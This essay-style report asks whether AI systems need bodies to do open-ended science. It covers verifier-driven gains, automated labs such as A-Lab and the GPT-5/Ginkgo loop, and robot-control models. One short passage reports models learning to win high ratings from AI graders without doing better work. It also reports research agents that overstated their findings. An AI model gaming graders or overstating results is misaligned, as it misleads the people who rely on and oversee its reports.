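These studies are small, and the models in the July and October tests are no longer the best. But the difficulty persisted in November with models that had already mastered ARC-AGI-3. Marcus had expected this in September, when he predicted that GPT-6 Astra would do best where answers can be verified and have many problems with open-ended tasks.

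Part of the gap comes from simple arithmetic. Suppose a system solves a problem correctly once in every 1,000 independent attempts. If a checker can recognise the correct answer, the system can make 5,000 attempts and keep the one that passes. Its chance of success is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

Without a checker, the system has to choose one of those 5,000 answers itself. If it chooses at random, its chance of success is still 0.1 per cent. The two systems are equally good at producing answers and differ only in their ability to recognise a good one. Checkers are available for proofs and puzzle games, but a research report has to be judged by its readers.

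Training probably widens the gap. Developers can automatically reward a model for millions of valid proofs, but not for asking good questions. People or other models have to rate the output instead, and the model can learn to get high ratings without doing better work. Mowshowitz thinks this happened to GPT-6.2 Astra, which he describes as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom. In his experience, it solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and it is good at producing work that AI graders rate highly. Silver and Sutton illustrate the same problem with a rater who judges a cake recipe that nobody has baked.

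### Body, experience or judgement

These failures are hard to blame on the lack of a body. People who invent training methods or write reports for Epoch AI also work almost entirely at a computer, so the models had access to much the same actions as the people who did better. A proponent of embodiment could reply that those people's judgement grew out of a childhood spent handling things, which Anderson's survey makes believable for humans. But then the effect of lacking a body should be greatest in work that involves physical objects. Researchers could test this by comparing how far models trail people on open-ended tasks in machine learning and in the design of laboratory equipment. If the gap were much wider for equipment, the lack of a body, or at least of physical experience, would be a likely cause; if it were about the same, the cause would be something else.

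A lack of experience is a more plausible explanation. The experts who rejected the agents' work had spent years learning which of their own ideas failed and what their colleagues thought of the rest. An agent typically starts each project with the same parameters and no memory of the last one. ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a model can gain from remembering what it has done, although its games last hours at most, not the decades of a research career. However, the agents in Epoch AI's October test received plenty of feedback from their own experiments and still overstated their findings.

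Researchers could test this explanation by giving two copies of an agent twenty research projects in a row, with experts honestly assessing each project when it ended. One copy would keep its notes and continue learning, while the other would start afresh each time. If only the first copy improved, and its later projects met the standard its early ones had missed, then the early projects fell short because the agent lacked experience.

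The third possibility is that the models produce good ideas but can't tell which ones they are. Epoch AI found that they prefer their own work to better work by people, which is some evidence for this. To test it, researchers could give an experienced scientist everything an agent produced during a project, including the ideas it dropped, and let the scientist select from it but not add to it. If the scientist's selection passes review where the agent's own selection failed, the agent's weakness is judgement. If nothing the agent produced is good enough, it lacks good ideas. Alpöge's work with Claude is a rough precedent, since he chose the approach and the model did much of the work that followed, but he contributed more than that choice.

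People may learn judgement from experience, in which case the two tests would give related results. An agent that kept its memory through twenty projects should then need the scientist's help less and less. If it became a better engineer over those projects but kept choosing the wrong results to report, more experience of the same kind would probably not be enough to teach it judgement.

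## How laboratory robots and robot-control models perform

If contact with the physical world makes a system better at research, the effect should appear in machines that run laboratories or control robots. Automated laboratories have produced findings since 2009, and language models now direct some of them. Robots that must handle unfamiliar rooms and objects have progressed more slowly, and much of their knowledge comes from models trained on text and images.

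### Adam and A-Lab

*The Automation of Science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) described Adam, a robot scientist that studied yeast. Biologists did not know which genes coded for some yeast enzymes, so Adam used a logical model of yeast metabolism to guess them. To test each guess, it fed a strain lacking that gene chemicals connected with the enzyme's reaction and compared its growth with that of normal yeast. Its experiments supported 12 of its 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Adam had a body, made up of incubators, robot arms and instruments for measuring growth, but it could investigate only one kind of question.

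A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes solid materials. Its robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and measure the products with X-rays. Software then identifies the products and picks another recipe if the result is poor. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in 2023 that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and described the compounds as novel.

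In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the materials was new. About two-thirds were probably known materials in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal. The predictions had given each element its own position, and the software accepted that description on too little evidence. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, replied that a person could analyse the samples better, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

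A-Lab's robots worked as intended, and the dispute was about how to interpret the measurements. A-Lab had the direct access to raw data that Zhuang and colleagues call for, but it still seems to have misinterpreted those measurements.

### One loop, from hypothesis to next experiment

The most fully documented closed loop run by a language model is a project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes how GPT-5 searched for a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. The method mixes lysate, the contents of broken-open bacteria, with salts, sugars, other ingredients and DNA that codes for the protein. The ingredients affect one another, so the best mixture is hard to predict.

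One loop went roughly like this:

1. **Hypothesis.** GPT-5 noted that the ready-to-use building blocks of RNA were a large part of the cost, and suggested that the reaction could make or recycle them from cheaper chemicals.
2. **Design.** It wrote recipes for a plastic plate with 384 small wells. Each plate held 78 different mixtures, with four copies of each, plus controls.
3. **Check.** A program rejected any design that the equipment could not carry out, for example because a volume was out of range.
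4. **Experiment.** Robots filled the wells and usually kept them at 30°C for 20 hours. The test protein glows green, so an instrument could measure how much each well had made from its brightness.
5. **Next experiment.** Software returned the results to GPT-5, which analysed them, wrote a laboratory notebook entry and designed the next plates.

GPT-5 eventually concluded that simpler forms of the building blocks gave better value. It could partly replace one of them with an even cheaper ingredient, but the same kind of substitution failed for two others. The substitutions had looked equally reasonable on paper, so the loop needed a laboratory to determine which ones worked.

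Over six months and six rounds, GPT-5 designed 480 plates with 29,527 different mixtures. The whole project tested about 36,000. Only two plates had fundamental design errors. On one, GPT-5 had converted units incorrectly, and every well contained only two sugars.

### How much GPT-5 improved the process

Smith and colleagues compared their mixtures with the best published recipe, by Olsen and colleagues (2025). Yields depend heavily on the container, because reactions in small tubes get more oxygen than reactions in the wells of a plate:

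| Mixture | Cost per gram, tubes | Yield, tubes | Yield, 384-well plates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsen and colleagues' recipe | $698 | 2.39 g/L | about 0.25 g/L |
| Cheapest new mixture | $422 | 3.04 g/L | 0.29 g/L |
| Best new mixture across containers | $430 | 3.04 g/L | 0.72 g/L |

The cheapest mixture cost 40 per cent less per gram than the old recipe and produced 27 per cent more protein. People did the tube tests by hand, and the figures for the old recipe come from Olsen and colleagues' publication, not from a side-by-side test.

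GPT-5's share of the gain is unclear. The old recipe cost $1,676 per litre, and the cheapest new one cost about $1,283 ($422 per gram of protein × 3.04 grams per litre). More than four-fifths of that saving came from using less lysate and DNA, and the standard protocol, not GPT-5, set both amounts. GPT-5 found combinations of the other ingredients that made more protein despite these reductions. Ginkgo's staff also improved the lysate and the DNA after the third round. Before the next round, they gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access, more detailed data and Olsen and colleagues' paper. Results then improved sharply, but nobody can tell which of these changes was responsible.

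People also chose the goal, wrote the instructions that ran the machines, prepared and loaded the chemicals, and bought new ingredients that GPT-5 had proposed. They reformulated some of the chemicals so that the machines could dispense them more accurately, after GPT-5's notebook entries recorded very different results from identical wells. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the work still needed experienced operators, and that the results cover one protein and one version of the process. When the researchers tried one of the new mixtures on twelve other proteins, only six appeared in amounts large enough to see in a standard test.

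Some of GPT-5's explanations are also less well supported than its recipes. In the last round, the median yield was 0.253 grams per litre in mixtures containing spermidine, a cheap compound found in cells, and 0.131 in those without it. But GPT-5 may have added spermidine more often to mixtures that were better in other ways. GPT-5 intervened by choosing the mixtures, but isolating spermidine's effect would require pairs of mixtures that differ only in spermidine. Smith and colleagues say that such explanations need further experiments.

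An instrument could score every attempt at this task, much as a mathematical proof can be checked. In the first three rounds, a second language model, acting as a senior scientist, graded the designs before the robots ran them. Its grades had no obvious connection with success, since some of the best mixtures came from designs with low grades. The brightness of the wells showed which mixtures were good, so GPT-5 needed little judgement of its own. The project is good evidence that a language model can steer a long series of experiments towards a measurable goal, but it leaves open whether the model could have chosen a goal worth pursuing.

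### Other laboratories under a model's direction

BigHat Biosciences, a company with an automated laboratory, used Anthropic's Claude in a similar way to improve two antibody fragments. Claude proposed changes to the molecules, and the laboratory made and tested the new versions, according to Inc. Russia. TechRadar's *Anthropic wants to use Claude AI to help discover new lifesaving drugs* reports that the project tested about 1,010 variants in ten weeks. The best version of one fragment bound its target more than ten times as tightly as the original and stayed stable at temperatures 18°C higher. The other fragment clumped more than 100 times more slowly. These gains are large, and instruments could again measure each of them. Outside laboratories can also do the testing. TecnoAndroid's *Claude entra in laboratorio* reports that two companies made and tested proteins that Claude models had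 designed to bind 15 targets, and that the designs worked for 14.

Connecting a model to a laboratory used to take specialists weeks or months, because each instrument has its own software. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* introduced a common format that lets agents operate microscopes, robot arms and liquid-dispensing machines. TecnoAndroid reports that in a trial with Carnegie Mellon University, a Claude agent, without human help, judged the quality of its first result too low, changed its approach and ran a second experiment that met the target.

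However, noze's *Model Hardware Standard* points out that in all four published pilots, the agent produced a fixed script that then ran without it. While the script runs, the laboratory is more like the spray-painting robot that repeats its movements without looking. The agent is situated when it examines results and rewrites the script, which is often sufficient but would not be for a reaction that overheats within seconds.

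### Whether physical testing is now the bottleneck

If a project takes six months at a desk and six months in the laboratory, an AI that does the desk work ten times faster cuts the total from 12 months to 6.6. Doing the desk work instantly would save only another 0.6 months. Only faster experiments could shorten the project further, and cells still take as long to grow as before.

There is some evidence of this. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said on average that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical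 experiments and data collection. The survey drew its participants from online panels, so frequent users of AI may be overrepresented.

In a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, 54 per cent saw AI delivering value in regulatory documents and 1 per cent in laboratory work with real samples (R&D World, *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*). Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, said that AI's automation of laboratory work was in its "very early innings" (The Korea Times, *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program*, 2026). Anthropic has built its own laboratory because he thinks the final test in biology will remain physical for some time.

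AI has made hypotheses easier to produce, though, so they can pile up even if laboratories are testing more of them than before. Many of the extra ones may also be poor. A growing backlog therefore doesn't prove that testing is the only obstacle. Scientists also have to check AI's output, and they do some of this checking at a desk. Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that 89 per cent of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the time saved on such checks, and 46 per cent spend more than a quarter.

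When tests are scarce, it matters more which hypotheses get tested. A laboratory that can run ten experiments a month gains little from a system that suggests a thousand, unless the system can also pick the ten best. The agents that Epoch AI evaluated had trouble with this kind of selection. More laboratories would reduce the problem, because each bad idea would use up a smaller share of the available experiments, but they would not improve the agents' judgement.

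### Needing a laboratory and needing a body

A scientist needs a laboratory when the answer to a question depends on measurements that nobody has made. This need comes from the question, so it is the same for a person, a robot or a program. The claim that intelligence needs a body is different because it is about what a thinker needs, whatever the question.

Ginkgo's laboratory had sensors and effectors, so it and GPT-5 together formed an embodied system during the project. But in the early rounds, GPT-5 received only a file of yields from the laboratory. Technicians with pipettes could have given it the same evidence, though they would have needed far longer to test 29,527 mixtures, so the robots mattered for speed and cost. GPT-5 designed the entire first round of more than 7,500 mixtures using only what it had learned in training.

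GPT-5 later received more detailed data, including raw brightness readings, batch numbers for the chemicals, dispensing errors and actual incubation times. These could help a system tell a bad recipe from a blocked nozzle. If they did, that would support Zhuang and colleagues' case for giving the system more than a summary, and it would be a reason to record more about each experiment, whether a person or a robot performs it.

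The variety of scientific work is a better argument for robots. Ginkgo's machines move liquids between plates efficiently, but a general artificial scientist would also have to handle animals, soil samples and broken equipment. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that laboratories can so far automate only limited kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) add in *Position* that most research on robots uses solid, opaque objects, while chemists work with clear glass and small amounts of liquid.

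This is a reason to give an artificial scientist good hands, or access to them, but it isn't evidence that the system would reason worse without them. In the meantime, people could do the manual work, though more slowly.

### How a robot-control model works

General-purpose robots increasingly rely on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Brooks's engineers built each behaviour separately, whereas developers train these models on recordings of robots, usually controlled remotely by a person. The model learns to produce the movement that the person had the robot make in the same situation.

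Google DeepMind's RT-2, which Brohan, Brown and colleagues described in 2023, shows the principle most simply. Its developers started with a vision-language model that could already answer questions about pictures. They then taught it to write movements in the same way that it wrote words:

1. The model receives a camera image and an instruction, such as "pick up the apple", both converted into lists of numbers.
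2. It produces a short string of tokens. Each token stands for one part of a movement, such as how far to move the hand forward or how far to close the gripper.
3. Each part has 256 possible values. If the hand could move up to 10 centimetres forward or back in one step, each value would cover a little less than a millimetre.
4. The robot makes the movement and takes another picture, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a token that means it has finished.

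Many later models add a separate network that generates a smooth series of movements rather than one step at a time, but they usually still start from a pretrained vision-language model.

RT-2 was built on a model trained on text and images from the web because robot recordings cover so little of the world. When asked to pick up the extinct animal from a table of toys, it could pick out the plastic dinosaur and grasp it. It had learned how to grasp from the robot recordings, and what "extinct" means and what a dinosaur looks like from the web data.

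Brohan and colleagues also measured how much this knowledge helped. A version with 5 billion parameters, trained only on robot recordings, succeeded in about 9 per cent of tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings. A version of the same size that started from the pretrained model succeeded in about 42 per cent. A larger version that kept training on web data alongside the robot data reached about 63 per cent. In these experiments, knowledge learned from text and images improved physical control, which is the reverse of the order Brooks expected.

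### Unfamiliar homes and a shortage of data

In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that robots running its model π0.5 could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. The more homes the training data covered, the better the robots did in new ones. With about 100 homes, they performed nearly as well as robots that had trained in the test homes. When the developers left web data out of the training, the robots did worse, especially with unfamiliar types of object.

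Later that year, the company trained its robots on their own attempts and people's corrections, as well as on recordings. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, this more than doubled the number completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Silver and Sutton would have predicted that learning from consequences would help. But the robots improved at those physical tasks, which is different from being able to reason about a scientific problem.

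Robot-control models are still held back mainly by a shortage of training data. Physical Intelligence's earlier model π0 learned from about 10,000 hours of robot recordings, little more than one robot could collect in a year of continuous operation. Language models, by comparison, can draw on much of what people have written. Data from one robot is also hard to use on another, because robots differ in their sensors, joints and the way their makers define a task.

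At a conference in August 2026, Zhang Jianzhong, who runs the Chinese chip company Moore Threads, said that the models behind embodied AI were "at least five years behind" language models. Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Lags LLMs by at Least Five Years, Experts Say* (2026) reports that he compared most vision-language-action models, which have about 7 billion parameters, with GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Zhang, who has a commercial interest in selling processors, expects progress to require thousands of them or more. Other experts at the conference thought that large-scale use of embodied AI robots was three to eight years away, depending on the application.

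Gordon Cheng, a roboticist at the Technical University of Munich, doubts that robots need so much data. His team's robots watch people slice bread or sort oranges and work out the purpose of the actions, so they don't have to copy every movement. If this works widely, robots could catch up sooner than Zhang expects, and they could learn a lot about physical skills by watching someone else's body.

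### Whether robot training improves reasoning

In early results, models trained to control robots have mostly become worse at other things, though they might improve if bodily experience were a foundation for intelligence. In *PaLM-E*, Driess, Xia and colleagues (2023) trained language models on a mixture of images, text and robot tasks, then tested how well they could still produce language. The smallest model, with 12 billion parameters, lost 87 per cent of its original performance, while the largest, with 562 billion, lost only about 4 per cent. The training included much more than robot tasks, so the losses can't be attributed to those tasks alone.

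In *ChatVLA*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that robot training can overwrite the links between images and words that a model learned earlier. They avoided much of this damage by training the model on robot control first and then reintroducing images and text. On an exam of university-level questions with images, their model scored six times as high as an earlier robot-control model. This shows that their method preserved knowledge, but it doesn't show that controlling a robot added any.

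*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Physical Intelligence, examined robot-control models that have a pretrained part and a separate network for movement. When training let errors in the movement network alter the pretrained part, the robots followed instructions less well. They did better when the researchers blocked those changes and instead taught the pretrained part a simplified version of the movements.

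These results count only weakly against the idea that intelligence grows out of bodily experience. Almost any narrow training can make a network forget other things. The models also had little robot data, and it consisted mostly of choices made by people, so the models seldom had a chance to explore. They learned language before movement, whereas a child handles objects for a year or more before learning to talk.

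Better evidence that practice at acting can improve reasoning comes from systems without physical bodies. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model by trial and error on simple video games such as Snake. The model got better at mathematics problems with pictures and at university-level questions from several subjects, although the game training included no equations or worked solutions. Because the model had at most virtual embodiment, the result favours the view that experience matters more than the body that provides it.

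### What would support the need for a body

A convincing test would need robot training on a large scale. Developers could train two large models on the same text, then give one millions of hours of a robot's own trial and error and the other an equally large and varied set of software tasks, games and videos. They would then test both models on problems that don't involve robots, such as finding the flaw in a published experiment or deciding which of several research questions to pursue.

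If the robot-trained model did better only at questions about apparatus, that would show only that physical experience helps with physical work, which few people doubt. If it also did better at choosing research questions, that would support the view that a body contributes to thinking in general. A third model could learn from recordings of everything the robot sensed and did. If it matched the robot-trained model, the benefit would come from the data, and a system without a body could get it from another robot's recordings.

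Even if the robot-trained model clearly performed better, that would show only that a body helps. To support the stronger claim that human-level intellect requires a body, researchers would have to find that models with bodies reach the level of a human scientist, and that models without bodies stop improving before that point, whatever other experience they get.
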